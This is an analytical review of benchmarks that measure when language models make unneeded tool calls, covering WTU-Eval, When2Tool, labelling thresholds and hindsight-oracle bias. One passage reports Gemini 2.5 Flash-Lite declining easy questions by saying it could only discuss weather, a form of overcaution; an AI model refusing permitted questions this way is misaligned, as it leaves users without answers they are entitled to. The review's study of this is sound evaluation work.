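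Zhang and colleagues ran a prompt-format condition that comes close to the missing control. On GSM8K problems without distracting text, Qwen3-32B scored 94.0% with ordinary reasoning, 80.0% with the tool-calling format alone and 77.6% with a working calculator, so the format alone accounted for 14 of the 16 points lost. The smaller Qwen3-4B lost about 5 points to the format and ended at 51.2% with the calculator, so most of its loss came after it could make calls. On HotpotQA, the format barely lowered Qwen3-32B's score.

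Required output formats can also lower scores in tests without tools. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) tested ten models on reasoning problems, with instructions to write their output in JSON, XML, Markdown or LaTeX. On average, these instructions lowered accuracy by 5.8 points for Qwen3-32B and 6.6 for Qwen3-8B. Accuracy rose slightly for three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4-nano. The open models recovered most of the lost accuracy when they answered freely first and then reformatted the answer.

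*Capacity, Not Format* (2026) gives a plausible reason for the difference. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the same in JSON as in free text when a task was well within its ability, while models closer to their limit lost accuracy in JSON. If this is right, the small Llama models of 2023 were among the most likely to lose accuracy when given a long prompt with a strict format, so WTU-Eval's figures for them are weak evidence of whether they could tell when to call a tool.

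Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, tested DeepEyesV2, a model trained to write code that manipulates images. After the model wrote a tool call, they replaced the result with an empty placeholder and let it finish its answer. On 90.0% of questions about real-world images, its answer was right or wrong just as it had been in the normal run. When they forbade tools altogether, the agreement was 82.9%. For this model, writing the call seems to have influenced the answer even when nothing came back. A second image model, Thyme, kept nearly the same pattern of right and wrong answers whether they removed the result or the call, so the effect does not hold for every model.

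### What the fine-tuning changed

Ning and colleagues also tried to train Llama2-7B to make better decisions. They collected 4,000 examples from the training portions of the general datasets and had GPT-4 write the opening thought for each, such as noting that the passage already contains the answer. They then trained the model on these thoughts and the actions that followed. They report a 14% average improvement in performance and a 16.8% decrease in "incorrect tool usage". Both figures match average changes, in percentage points, over three of the five general datasets.

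| Dataset | Accuracy, before → after | Call rate, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| BoolQ | 32.5% → 44.75% | 13.75% → 1.25% |
| PIQA | 18.75% → 41.75% | 36.5% → 2.25% |
| HellaSwag | 20% → 27% | 5% → 1.25% |
| Average change | +14.1 points | −16.8 points |

The fall in "incorrect tool usage" is the same as the fall in call rate, because every call on a general question counts as incorrect. The training questions all came from general datasets, so the right action was always to answer directly, and a model that had learned never to call a tool would have done even better on this measure. The paper gives no results for the trained model on the tool datasets, so it is unknown whether the training improved the model's judgment or just suppressed its calls.

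Much of the accuracy gain must have come from something other than fewer calls. With Wikipedia search available, accuracy on PIQA rose by 33 points, from 10% to 43%. The model had been calling the tool on only 11% of the questions, so at least 22 of those points came from questions on which it had made no call. With the translator available, HellaSwag accuracy rose from 19% to 25%, although the call rate was zero both before and after. The most likely explanation is that training on 4,000 correctly formatted examples taught the model the format.

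The "before" scores are also inconsistent. The BoolQ score matches the chat version of Llama2-7B in the paper's full results, while the PIQA and HellaSwag scores match the base version. The average gain would be 6.6 points if every "before" score came from the base version, and 11.4 if every one came from the chat version. In the base comparison, BoolQ would get worse by about 10 points. Even after training, the model scored 27% on HellaSwag while making almost no tool calls, half of what the base version scored without tools.

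### Later tests of the same question

The models in WTU-Eval are obsolete. OpenAI retired Text-Davinci-003 in January 2024, and its *Deprecations* page lists October 23, 2026 as the shutdown date for the last of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models, the family that ran ChatGPT in 2023. Later studies have examined the question in more detail. Cheng and colleagues determined need separately for each model, as the first section described, and *Redundant Checks Before Action* lists When2Tool as another benchmark of when a tool is needed. *To Call or Not to Call* compares need with utility and finds that even GPT-5.5's choices do not cleanly separate helpful calls from unhelpful ones.

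The closest successor to the comparison of R3 with R4 is the September 2026 experiment by Paturi and colleagues. They wrote 500 easy questions in ten subjects and paired each subject with a tool that could not answer its questions. For example, a model asked for the euro's currency code might have a currency converter. Unlike WTU-Eval, their experiment allowed calls and scored only the final answer.

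| Model | Correct, no tool | Correct, unneeded tool on offer | Call rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 99.4% | 23.4% | 7.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.6% | 59.4% | 19.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8% | 65.6% | 26.0% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 95.8% | 94.6% | 2.4% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 99.6% | 100.0% | 16.0% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 94.8% | 38.0% | 76.0% |

Across all six models, accuracy fell from 98.2% to 63.5% when unneeded tools were available. Flash-Lite's accuracy fell by 76 points, and its tool calls can explain at most 7.8 of them. When asked to name an instrument, it correctly answered "anemometer" without the tool, but with a weather tool available it replied that it could only provide weather information. It seems to have treated the tool's purpose as a limit on what it could discuss. Consistent with that interpretation, accuracy on the same questions rose to 64.4% with an added instruction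 that tools are optional and do not restrict what the model may answer. Llama 3.3, by contrast, called tools often enough that the calls could account for its whole loss.

Grok called the tool on 16% of the questions and answered every question correctly, so its calls were redundant but harmless to its answers. Under WTU-Eval's rule, it would have scored at most 84%. Flash-Lite made no calls on 92% of the questions but failed most of them, so it would have scored well on a test that only checked for unnecessary calls.

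Gemini 2.5 Flash judged the answers, and each question was run only once. Neither is likely to matter much, because the losses are large and the questions have short, checkable answers. A bigger limitation is that the result may not carry over to newer models, since the six tested date from 2024 and 2025 and two of them lost almost nothing.

Evidence on models from autumn 2026 is thin. *Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (2026) ran Gemini 3.8 Flash in a harness whose built-in tools the researchers could not switch off, though the study was not designed to test tool use. The model used a tool in 108 of 1,040 runs, and 97 of those 108 produced no answer. Gemini 4 Argon used no tools in its 86 runs in the same harness. Without matching runs that had no tools available, the results cannot show whether tool use caused the missing answers or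 whether Gemini 3.8 Flash used tools when it was already failing.

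## How can a benchmark tell whether a question needed a tool?

To count unnecessary calls, a benchmark must first label each question by whether it needed a tool. Evaluators have four main ways to do this. They can give every question in a dataset the same label, as WTU-Eval does. They can ask people to judge each question, or write questions that no model should be able to answer unaided. Or they can run the tested model without tools and see which questions it fails. The choice of method can change whether a call counts as unnecessary.

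### Labels fixed in advance

Giving every question in a dataset the same label takes the least work but leads to the most obvious mistakes. WTU-Eval labels every GSM8K problem as needing a tool, but in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* the small Llama 3.2 model solved 1,092 of the 1,319 problems without a tool at least half the time. The opposite mistake also occurs in WTU-Eval, where a question about where people eat takeaway meals belongs to a dataset labelled as needing no tool, even though the passage supplied with it leaves out the answer.

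Having people judge each question should work better. Li and colleagues built MeCa, their larger successor to MetaTool, by collecting scenarios from online text, designing 500 synthetic APIs to fit them, and generating queries around randomly chosen APIs. Human reviewers then checked that each query belonged in its category. MeCa contains 7,000 queries: 3,000 that need a tool, 3,000 that don't, and 1,000 that need a tool that isn't offered.

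Labeling is difficult because a reviewer has to judge what language models in general can do, and models differ. Cheng and colleagues complain that earlier labels mostly cover obvious cases, such as fetching the weather or paraphrasing a paragraph. Reviewers can agree on those, but the decision is harder for a model in less obvious cases.

Fixed labels also go out of date. MeCa has a separate set of 300 queries about when to look something up. Half concern common knowledge, such as the Earth orbiting the Sun, and half concern news from the few months before the benchmark was built, which the models supposedly had not seen. GPT-4-Turbo scored 84% on this set, and the older GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 86%. Li and colleagues attribute the lower score to GPT-4-Turbo knowing more recent news and so requesting fewer searches. If so, GPT-4-Turbo lost points for knowing the answers. The evidence is thin,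 since a two-point gap is at most six questions and nobody checked whether GPT-4-Turbo's own answers would have been right. But models trained since then have probably seen much of that news, and for them the labels are wrong.

Evaluators can slow this ageing by constructing questions that a model can't answer from memory. Soni (2026), in *ToolFailBench*, wrote tasks in fields such as finance and medicine whose tools return values that a model would not guess. *To Call or Not to Call* has a task in which models square numbers of 4 to 40 digits. This makes the "needed" label fairly safe, at least for the longer numbers, but doesn't help with the "not needed" label. Soni's benchmark also has control questions, which come with the same tools but should be answered directly, and someone still has to decide that a model can answer them. Constructed questions may also be too easy to spot. A model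 could do well by calling a tool whenever it sees a strange name or a very long number, and still decide badly on ordinary questions.

### When2Tool

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) combines construction with a check on real models. Its benchmark, When2Tool, has 18 environments, each a type of task with its own tools. They fall into three categories, depending on whether the model has to judge what it can compute, what it knows, or how reliably it can carry out a procedure. Each category has five environments with independent tasks and one in which three steps depend on each other. The table gives an example from each category.

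| Category | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computation | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | (39006255142 × 342002902703) − 702386298 |
| Knowledge | The year of the first Moon landing | The year of the Treaty of Tordesillas | The year of the "Accord of Velmorath", which is fictional |
| Reliable execution | The output of code that prints the length of "hello" | The output of code that sums the squares of 1 to 5 | The output of code that repeatedly halves a number if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd, and counts the steps from 27 to 1 |

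Every environment has 50 test tasks at each level, which makes 2,700 in total. The tools run offline and return the same result every time. A program checks the answers, so the scores don't depend on a judge model.

Sun and colleagues checked the difficulty levels by running six models on all the tasks without tools. The last column below comes from a separate test on the 2,250 unchained tasks, in which the models had tools and a prompt that neither encouraged nor discouraged their use.

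| Model | Easy, no tools | Medium, no tools | Hard, no tools | Calls on 2,250 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 37.0% | 25.2% | 6.3% | 2,709 |
| Qwen3-4B | 74.4% | 61.2% | 20.4% | 2,118 |
| Qwen3-14B | 77.9% | 58.1% | 15.2% | 2,211 |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.8% | 69.1% | 21.3% | 2,404 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 69.8% | 48.9% | 9.4% | 3,708 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 74.7% | 63.7% | 20.6% | 4,377 |

The hard tasks are clearly harder, but the easy and medium tasks are only 15 points apart on average. Qwen3-1.7B fails most of the easy tasks, and Qwen3-32B does about as well on medium tasks as Llama-3.1-8B does on easy ones. A tool call on an "easy" task is therefore not always redundant.

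Hard questions don't always need a tool either, because some of their answers are probably in the training data. One hard task asks whether 104,729 is prime, and that number is well known as the 10,000th prime. The answer to the step-counting task in the table, 111, is a standard example in writing about that procedure. The fictional facts are less likely to be in the training data, but the paper prints the year of the Accord of Velmorath, so a future model may well be trained on it.

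The paper's appendix also gives wrong answers to three of its sample tasks, including a determinant printed as −17 that should be −36. These errors may be only in the write-up, but if the answer key had similar ones, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong and therefore counted as needing a tool.

The paper summarizes the call counts as more than one per task, which is true of four of the six models and nearly true of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-14B. On the 750 easy tasks, Qwen3-1.7B made 864 calls and Llama-3.3-70B made 1,482.

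A model that used tools on every easy task without wasting any calls would make 800 calls. One environment takes two calls per task, a search and then a request to read the document it finds, and the other 14 take one. Llama-3.3-70B therefore made at least 682 surplus calls, even if every easy task had needed a tool. It's harder to say how many of the rest were redundant, because Llama-3.3-70B fails about a quarter of the easy tasks without tools. The totals also don't give a call rate, since five calls on one task count the same as one call on each of five tasks.

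All six models are from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, so these counts are weak evidence of how often the leading models of late 2026 call tools unnecessarily.

### Labels from the model's own failures

In their experiments on predicting need from a model's internal activity, Sun and colleagues ran each model without tools and labeled a task as needing a tool if that model failed it. They used these labels instead of the difficulty levels, which avoids guessing what models in general can do.

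Its main drawback is that every model gets a different test. If Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.2-3B both called the calculator on every one of Cheng and colleagues' arithmetic problems, 86% of Qwen's calls would be redundant but only 48% of Llama's, although the two behaved identically. Improving a model's arithmetic without changing how often it calls the calculator would also increase its redundant calls. Comparing each model with the two trivial policies under its own labels is therefore better than ranking models by their raw rates.

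Anything that goes wrong in the no-tool run also affects the labels. Claude Haiku 4.5's odd result on GSM8K is a likely example. *To Call or Not to Call* limited model outputs to 512 tokens. A model that could square a 22-digit number by long multiplication might run out of tokens before finishing and be counted as needing a calculator. That label is fair for a product with the same limit, but it is a less reliable measure of what the model can do.

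### How many correct answers are enough?

Models often answer the same question correctly on one run and incorrectly on the next, so an evaluator has to decide how often a model must be right without a tool before the tool counts as unneeded. Published rules differ a lot. The table shows how likely each rule is to label a question as needing a tool when the model answers it correctly 60% or 95% of the time.

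| Rule for "needs a tool" | Right 60% of the time | Right 95% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong in a single run (Sun and colleagues) | 40% | 5% |
| Right in fewer than 4 of 8 runs (*The Tool-Overuse Illusion*) | 17% | almost 0% |
| Wrong at least once in 10 runs (Cheng and colleagues) | 99% | 40% |

Labels from a single run are noisy. For the 60% question, two such labels would disagree 48% of the time. The other two rules each label that question more consistently, but they nearly always disagree with each other.

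Extra runs also affect these two rules differently. If the rule is a fixed share of correct answers, such as half, more runs make the label more accurate. If the rule is no failures, more runs make it stricter. A model with a probability $p$ of answering correctly will fail at least once in $N$ runs with probability $1 - p^N$, which rises towards 1 as $N$ grows unless the model is perfect. Cheng and colleagues' data show this effect. The average share of arithmetic problems counted as needing a tool rose from 26.2% with 5 runs to 32.0% with 10 and 34.7% with 15. On TruthfulQA, it rose from 22.5% to 28.2% and then 31.4%. They write that their conclusions don't depend on the number of runs, but in their sensitivity analysis they report only the labels, not how often the models' choices disagreed with them.

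Open-ended answers raise the same problem because they can be partly right. *To Call or Not to Call* scores the accuracy of such answers from 0 to 1 and counts anything below about 0.9 as needing help. By that standard, GPT-OSS-120B needed a web search for 350 of 500 requests to describe a person, place or thing, though a lower cutoff would give a smaller number.

*The Tool-Overuse Illusion* concedes that even 1,024 runs per question can't locate the exact point at which a model should start calling tools. More runs would not help, because that point depends on what calls and errors cost. Let $p$ be the chance of a correct answer without the tool, $q$ the chance with it, $c$ the cost of a call and $E$ the cost of a wrong answer. Answering directly costs $(1-p)E$ on average, and calling the tool costs $c + (1-q)E$. The call is worth making when

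$$p < q - \frac{c}{E}$$

Suppose the model that is right 60% of the time can run a search that costs one cent, including the value of the user's time, and leads to a correct answer 95% of the time.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Average cost of answering directly | Average cost of searching | Search if unaided accuracy is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 cents | 0.8 cents | 1.1 cents | 45% |
| $1 | 40 cents | 6 cents | 94% |
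| $100 | $40 | $5.01 | just under 95% |

With a threshold of 0.5, a benchmark would label the search redundant in all three rows. That is right for a trivial question in the first row and clearly wrong in the other two. Under these assumptions, 0.5 is the correct threshold only if a wrong answer is about 2.2 times as bad as a call. Most people who ask an assistant about a medicine or a contract would put the ratio far higher. The strict rule suits those users better, and Cheng and colleagues defend it on similar grounds, arguing that a model that is only sometimes right may still benefit from help. It would be a poor rule for casual questions when the tools are slow or expensive.

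The calculation also needs a value for $q$, and estimating it requires a run in which the model is forced to use the tool. If the tool makes the model less accurate, no call is worth making.

An evaluator can avoid choosing a threshold by reporting how often a model calls tools at each level of no-tool accuracy. Readers can then choose a threshold that suits their own use. *The Tool-Overuse Illusion* does this with 11 bands of accuracy and finds that models don't consistently call tools less as they become more reliable. However, its average of 2.2 calls per question for Qwen3-8B in the band above 90% accuracy looks doubtful. Most of the test questions come from GSM8K, and elsewhere the paper reports only 0.56 calls per simple GSM8K question for the same model.

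### When a redundant call is worth making

A no-tool run shows whether the model would have been right without the tool, but the model doesn't have that information when it decides whether to call it. *To Call or Not to Call* defines a best possible policy that sees the results with and without the tool, so it treats this policy as an upper bound rather than something a real system could follow. A model that is 60% sure of an answer is making a sensible decision when it looks it up, even if the search only confirms that answer.

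For the same reason, a high rate of confirmations is weak evidence of waste. If a model is right 95% of the time and checks every answer with a perfect tool, 95% of its checks will be confirmations, but the other 5% may make the checking worthwhile. Guo and colleagues used a judge model to classify what tools contributed to DeepEyesV2's answers. On tasks that involved reading text in images, 63.6% of cases were "redundant confirmation", as were 56.6% on charts, meaning that the tool mainly reaffirmed the answer the model already had. Stronger evidence of waste is that, in the models they studied, tools confirmed answers or failed to fix them much more often than they corrected a mistake, so the checks caught too few errors to be worthwhile.

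A model can also check too much. *CARE-PO* (2026), a paper on reducing the number of calls in longer tasks, uses "over-verification" for continuing to confirm a fact after the model has enough information to finish. It treats an exact repeat of an earlier call, with the same tool and arguments, as the clearest case of a repeated call. A second identical calculation would probably add nothing, though repeating a search for a live price might make sense.

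A model may also need fresh information even when its memory happens to be correct. Suppose someone asks who the prime minister of a country is, and the person the model remembers is still in office. The no-tool run gives the right answer, so the benchmark labels the tool "not needed". But without a search, the model couldn't know whether there had been an election since its training ended. Repeated runs don't fix this, because the model would give the same remembered name every time.

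Other users want a source they can cite, which a model can't reliably supply from memory. A tool call doesn't guarantee one either. *TRACER* (2026), which tests whether models can link their claims to evidence from tools, describes models that cite a retrieved passage while relying on something else, or that extract the text from an image and never use it. When users want a source, the simplest solution is to ask for one in the question and score it. An answer without a source then fails in the no-tool run, so the search counts as needed.

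*OverAct* (2026), which studies models that do more than the user asked, provides some evidence on what users want. Its benchmark lists the minimum set of calls for each request and counts all others as excess. For the excess calls in 100 sampled episodes, annotators judged whether they would have wanted each one as the user. They did not want 71.2% of them, were neutral about 17.0% and wanted 11.8%. They rejected excess calls most often when the request was precise and least often when it was vague. This is only indirect evidence about checks, because the annotators were judging additional actions in general and checks are usually less intrusive.

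## Did the call improve the answer?

A model can need a tool and still get nothing from it, for example if it has no information about an obscure company and a search returns none either. *To Call or Not to Call*, by Wu, Das and colleagues, therefore measures need and utility separately, on the same questions. It also examines which calls a model should make when it can't make them all.

### Need, utility and affordability

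Let $s_0(x)$ be the model's score on question $x$ in the no-tool run and $s_1(x)$ its score in the forced-tool run, both between 0 and 1. The model needs help if $s_0(x)$ is below about 0.9 or, on questions scored right or wrong, if it gets the question wrong. The tool's utility is the difference between the two scores:

$$u(x) = s_1(x) - s_0(x)$$

Affordability adds a price. With a budget $B$ and a cost $c$ per call, the model can make at most $K = \lfloor B/c \rfloor$ calls. The best it could do is to spend them on $S_K$, the $K$ questions with the largest positive utility (or fewer, if fewer than $K$ have any), for a total gain of

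$$G_K = \sum_{x \in S_K} u(x)$$

These formulas describe what a model should do. Wu and colleagues compare this with whether the model calls the tool in a free-choice run and whether its replies indicate a need for help. To get these replies, they show the model a question without describing any tool and ask whether it needs help or knows the answer. The replies change noticeably across the three wordings they use. The researchers also treat every call in the free-choice run as a sign that the model expects the tool to help. This is a strong assumption, since a model may call a tool simply because its training rewarded calls.

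### The limit set by the no-tool answer

No score can exceed 1, so the no-tool score limits how much a tool can help or hurt:

$$-s_0(x) \le u(x) \le 1 - s_0(x)$$

If a model scores 0.95 unaided, a tool can add at most 0.05 but can take away up to 0.95.

An answer that already has full marks can't improve, which explains part of Wu and colleagues' finding that tools help most where the model needs them. In one check, they took questions where GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, had earned full marks for completeness without a search. With a search, 11.4% of the answers got a lower mark. The lack of improvement isn't evidence about search, because no mark could have risen. The drops are more informative, although some of those marks might also have fallen if the model had answered again without searching.

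### Seven models and six tasks

The experiments cover six open models and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Three tasks use web search:

- **Entity:** 500 requests for a paragraph about a person, place or thing mentioned in real ChatGPT conversations. Nearly half of the subjects have no Wikipedia page.
- **InVivoQuery:** 500 real user questions, half of which had originally triggered a search.
- **BFCL:** 314 short factual questions taken from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a benchmark for tool calling.

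The other three use a calculator. They are GSM-Hard (school word problems with very large numbers), chains of multiplications, and squares of long numbers.

The table shows the results for Entity. "Best in hindsight" takes the higher of the no-tool and forced-search scores for each question. The random column, calculated from the paper's figures, gives the expected score if the model made the same number of searches on randomly chosen questions.

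| Model | No search | Forced search | Free choice (call rate) | Same call rate at random | Best in hindsight (call rate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-Instruct | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
| Mistral-3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
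| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |

GPT-OSS and Qwen3-30B-A3B were good at selecting which questions to search on. GPT-OSS gained 11 of the 15 points that forced search would have added, with fewer than a third of forced search's calls. The other five models did about as well as random selection, though three of them searched on nearly every question and so were barely selective.

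Mistral and Llama both scored 0.70 by free choice, one by never searching and the other by always searching. (Another table in the paper lists 172 searches for Mistral and 340 for Llama. The figures above fit the scores better, since Mistral's free-choice score equals its no-search score and Llama's equals its forced-search score.)

The hindsight score minus the no-search score is the total gain on questions where search helped, divided by the number of all questions. The hindsight score minus the forced-search score is the total loss on questions where search hurt, divided by the same number. For GPT-OSS, the gain is 0.20 and the loss is 0.05. For GPT-5.5, they are 0.09 and 0.08, so the net change of 0.01 is the difference between two much larger changes, as with repaired and broken answers.

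### 500 questions, one model

Wu and colleagues also sort the Entity scores into low (up to 0.1), middle, and high (0.9 or above) bands. For GPT-OSS-120B, forced search moved answers between bands as follows.

| Score without search | Questions | Moved up | Same band | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low or middle (needed help) | 350 | 154 | 188 | 8 |
| High (already answered well) | 150 | – | 102 | 48 |
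| All | 500 | 154 | 290 | 56 |

Search moved an answer up a band in 44% of the cases where the model needed help, so whether the model needs help is a poor measure of whether a search will improve its answer. The rate may be low partly because the search tool returned only titles, short snippets and links for five results, not full pages.

Of the answers that were already good, 32% got worse with the tool call. For example, one prompt asked the model what it knew about "Sky Blue". Without a search, the model described the colour and scored 1. With a search, it read about Coventry City, a football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and its paragraph about the club scored 0.58. Its errors included reversing the old and new names of the club's stadium.

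The hindsight policy searches on about 300 of the 500 questions, but only 154 answers moved up a band. Nearly half of its searches therefore raised the score only within a band. If an answer scores 0.70 without a search and 0.75 with one, the policy searches, although a second answer without a search might also have scored 0.75.

### Three ways to fail

The models fail in different ways, which an average score would hide.

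GPT-OSS-120B judges fairly well when it needs help, and its calls largely match its stated needs. It is weaker at predicting whether a search will provide that help. When Wu and colleagues repeated the Entity task with the Perplexity search engine, GPT-OSS made 144 searches, of which 79 raised the answer to a higher band and 65 did not. It also skipped 94 searches that would have raised the answer's band.

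Llama-3.2-3B calls tools regardless of whether it answers that it needs them, and it often cannot use the results. With the calculator, its accuracy on GSM-Hard fell from 18% to 2%, as 10 wrong answers became right and 219 right answers became wrong. When asked to square long numbers, it called the calculator for all 1,000 questions and got every one wrong. Four of the other open models each solved at least 95% of these problems with the same calculator. Calling the calculator was the right decision for the squares, so better decisions about when to call would not have fixed Llama's score on them.

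GPT-5.5 sometimes calls tools it doesn't need and sometimes fails to call tools it does need. It got 99% of the multiplication chains right without a calculator but called it for 66% of them. On GSM-Hard, it rarely said it needed help but made calls on 29% of the questions. On Entity, it searched for about a third of the subjects and scored the same as it would have without searching.

Some of the harm that search appears to do to GPT-5.5 may come from flaws in the test. On BFCL, its accuracy fell from 65% without search to 57% with forced search. For a question about who is chief executive of Berkshire Hathaway, the answer key lists Warren Buffett. Greg Abel replaced him in January 2026, so a model that looked up the current chief executive would be marked wrong. Another question, taken from a longer chain, is "What is the second single of the album?", with no indication of which album.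 These flaws matter less for weaker models because search corrects so many of their other answers. GPT-OSS, for instance, rose from 38% to 76%.

### What the factuality score measures

On Entity and InVivoQuery, another model, GPT-4o, scores each answer. It splits the answer into separate claims and checks each one with a web search. The score is the share of claims it finds correct, and an answer with no claims scores 0.

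This measures whether the answer's statements are true, not whether the answer is useful. Two safe sentences can score 1, more than a detailed paragraph with one mistake. "I don't know" scores 0, the same as a completely invented biography. An accurate paragraph about a football club could earn full marks even if the user wanted to know about a colour. The method may also favour answers written after a search, because GPT-4o can find the same web pages and confirm the answer's claims.

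Three people checked GPT-4o's verdicts on 100 answers and agreed with 99.7%, 99.9% and 92.1% of them. These figures are less reassuring than they look because the checkers saw each verdict and were asked whether they agreed, which tends to produce agreement. The third checker also agreed with the other two barely more than chance would predict. Wu and colleagues call the check limited, and it doesn't test whether GPT-4o missed claims when it split up the answers.

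The calculator tasks avoid these problems because a program checks the final number against the correct one. Their results support the general claim that models call tools they don't need, but are weaker evidence that those calls do harm. On the multiplication chains, using the calculator almost never turned a correct answer into a wrong one for GPT-OSS, Gemma or the two Qwen models.

### Can chance produce the hindsight score?

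GPT-5.5's score of 0.94 comes from choosing the better of two answers after seeing both scores, which raises the result even if the tool does nothing. The score suggests that better decisions about when to search would remove more than half of the model's errors, but that estimate may be too high.

Suppose a model has an 85% chance of getting each question right, with or without a tool. In two independent runs, it fails both times on $0.15^2 = 2.25\%$ of the questions. Taking the better run on each question therefore gives 97.75% accuracy, although no policy for using the tool could beat 85%. This is the most that chance can add here, and the effect is smaller if the model's errors are concentrated on a few questions.

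| Chance of a correct answer, with or without the tool | Average accuracy | Better of two runs |
|---|---|---|
| 85% on every question | 85% | 97.75% |
| 100% on half the questions, 70% on the other half | 85% | 95.5% |
| 100% on 85% of the questions, 0% on the rest | 85% | 85% |

The same problem occurs in research on routing, where a system sends each question to one of several models. Chen (2026), in *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?*, separates two easily confused quantities. If two options succeed on a question with probabilities $p$ and $q$, the best choice made in advance succeeds with probability $\max(p, q)$. The chance that at least one of two independent attempts succeeds is $1 - (1-p)(1-q)$, which is never lower and usually higher. A tool policy has to choose before it sees the answers, so only $\max(p, q)$ is a fair target.

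Entity scores can be anywhere between 0 and 1, so the 97.75% figure doesn't apply directly. But the higher of any two scores equals their average plus half the difference between them. GPT-5.5's two averages, 0.85 and 0.86, have a midpoint of 0.855. For the higher scores to average 0.94, its scores with and without search must differ by about 0.17 per question on average, which is a change in one claim in a six-claim paragraph. Its gains and losses are also almost equal, as chance alone would produce. The results could therefore mean either that search makes no difference to GPT-5.5 or that it helps on many questions and hurts on many others.

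The paper doesn't settle which is right. It describes no repeat runs and doesn't list the problem among its limitations. Wu and colleagues ran the open models at temperature 0, where a model always picks its most likely next token. This removes most of the randomness from those models' answers, but not from GPT-4o's scoring. The open models' hindsight scores may still depend on accidents of wording that no policy could predict. GPT-5.5 doesn't offer temperature 0 and ran at 1, so its 0.94 is the most subject to chance. Chance can't fully explain the GPT-OSS result, because its gains were four times its losses.

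### How large the effect is in practice

Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *The Capability Frontier*, measured the bias for 21 models on 16 benchmarks, with ten runs per question. For $L$ equally good options with $G$ runs each and a run-to-run spread of $\sigma$, they approximate it as

$$\text{bias} \approx \sigma\sqrt{\frac{2\ln L}{G}}$$

The bias grows with the number of options and shrinks with the number of runs. With ten runs, choosing the best model for each question gave an average score of 89.4%, which fell to 88.8% after correcting for the bias. The largest drop was on the coding benchmark BigCodeBench, from 53.6% to 49.1%. Wu and colleagues compare only two options, which limits the bias, but they run each option only once, and the bias is largest with a single run.

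Choosing the best option for each problem can appear to help much more than it does, even when the options are nearly identical. In *Oracle Gaps in Reliability Coverage*, Cakiroglu, Dalkilic and Kurban (2026) trained five copies of the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B, changing only the random seed. They sampled 16 answers per problem from each copy on 240 geometry problems and counted a problem as covered if a copy solved it at least 10% of the time. Choosing the best copy for each problem appeared to cover 11.3 percentage points more problems than the best single copy. When they shuffled the answers to each problem among the copies, which erases any real specialization, the gap was still 9.6 points on average. When they used half of the answers to choose a copy and the other half to score it, the gap shrank to 2.0 points.

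Using separate samples for choosing and scoring lowers the measured gain less when the options really differ. *When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) chooses how many answers a model should sample for each science problem before taking a majority vote. The apparent gains in best achievable accuracy were 14 points for a Qwen model and 17 for a Llama model, and using separate samples lowered them by 2.2 and 2.6 points.

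### What repeated runs would show

A hindsight score takes the better of a no-tool answer and a forced-tool answer to each question. The simplest control is to run the model twice without the tool and take the better of those two answers. If the control scores as high, the hindsight score is no evidence that the tool helped.

*When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool* (Chen, 2026) made the equivalent comparison for models, using 30 answers from each of three models to 500 mathematics problems. One attempt by each model produced at least one correct answer on about 98.0% of the problems, as did three attempts by the smallest model, Nemotron Nano 9B, which was right 96.1% of the time on a single attempt. A hindsight score from single runs can also be unstable. For one pair of models, it ranged from 95.2% to 98.0%, depending only on which of the 30 answers was used.

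A second control is to use one pair of runs to choose which questions get a call and another pair to score the answers. The evaluator runs the model twice without the tool and twice with it, so each pair has one run of each kind. The table compares two made-up sets of questions on which the model scores 85% both with and without the tool. In the first set, the tool has no effect. In the second, it raises the chance of a correct answer from 70% to 100% on half of the questions and lowers it from 100% to 70% on the other half.

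| | Tool does nothing | Tool helps on half, hurts on half |
|---|---|---|
| Best choice in advance | 85% | 100% |
| Better of two runs | 97.75% | 100% |
| Choose on one pair, score on another | 85% | 89.5% |

Taking the better of two runs hardly distinguishes the two sets, but using separate runs does. (The last row assumes no call when the first pair ties.) However, separate runs understate what a perfect policy could achieve, because a single pair of runs often favors the wrong option. On average, the true optimum lies between the two estimates, and more runs bring them closer together.

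Wu and colleagues already have some of the data for this. They ran GPT-OSS on Entity with four search engines, and forced search scored between 0.75 and 0.78 with each engine. They could use the Google results to choose which questions to search and the Brave results to score those searches. They would still need a second no-tool run.

### Comparing the answer before and after a call

Another approach avoids separate runs by interrupting the model. *ToolGate* (2026) studies models that answer multiple-choice questions about images and may call several tools per question. The researchers made the model pick an option just before and just after each call. 78.3% of calls didn't change the chosen option. Changes from wrong to right and from right to wrong were about equally common.

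*TACO* (2026) values a call with the same subtraction, taking the score of the answer after the call minus the score of the answer before it. Both answers share everything up to the call, so luck in the earlier reasoning largely cancels out. The difference reflects both the tool's result and any extra reasoning that follows it, so a model that would have corrected itself on a second look without the tool gets credit for a useful call.

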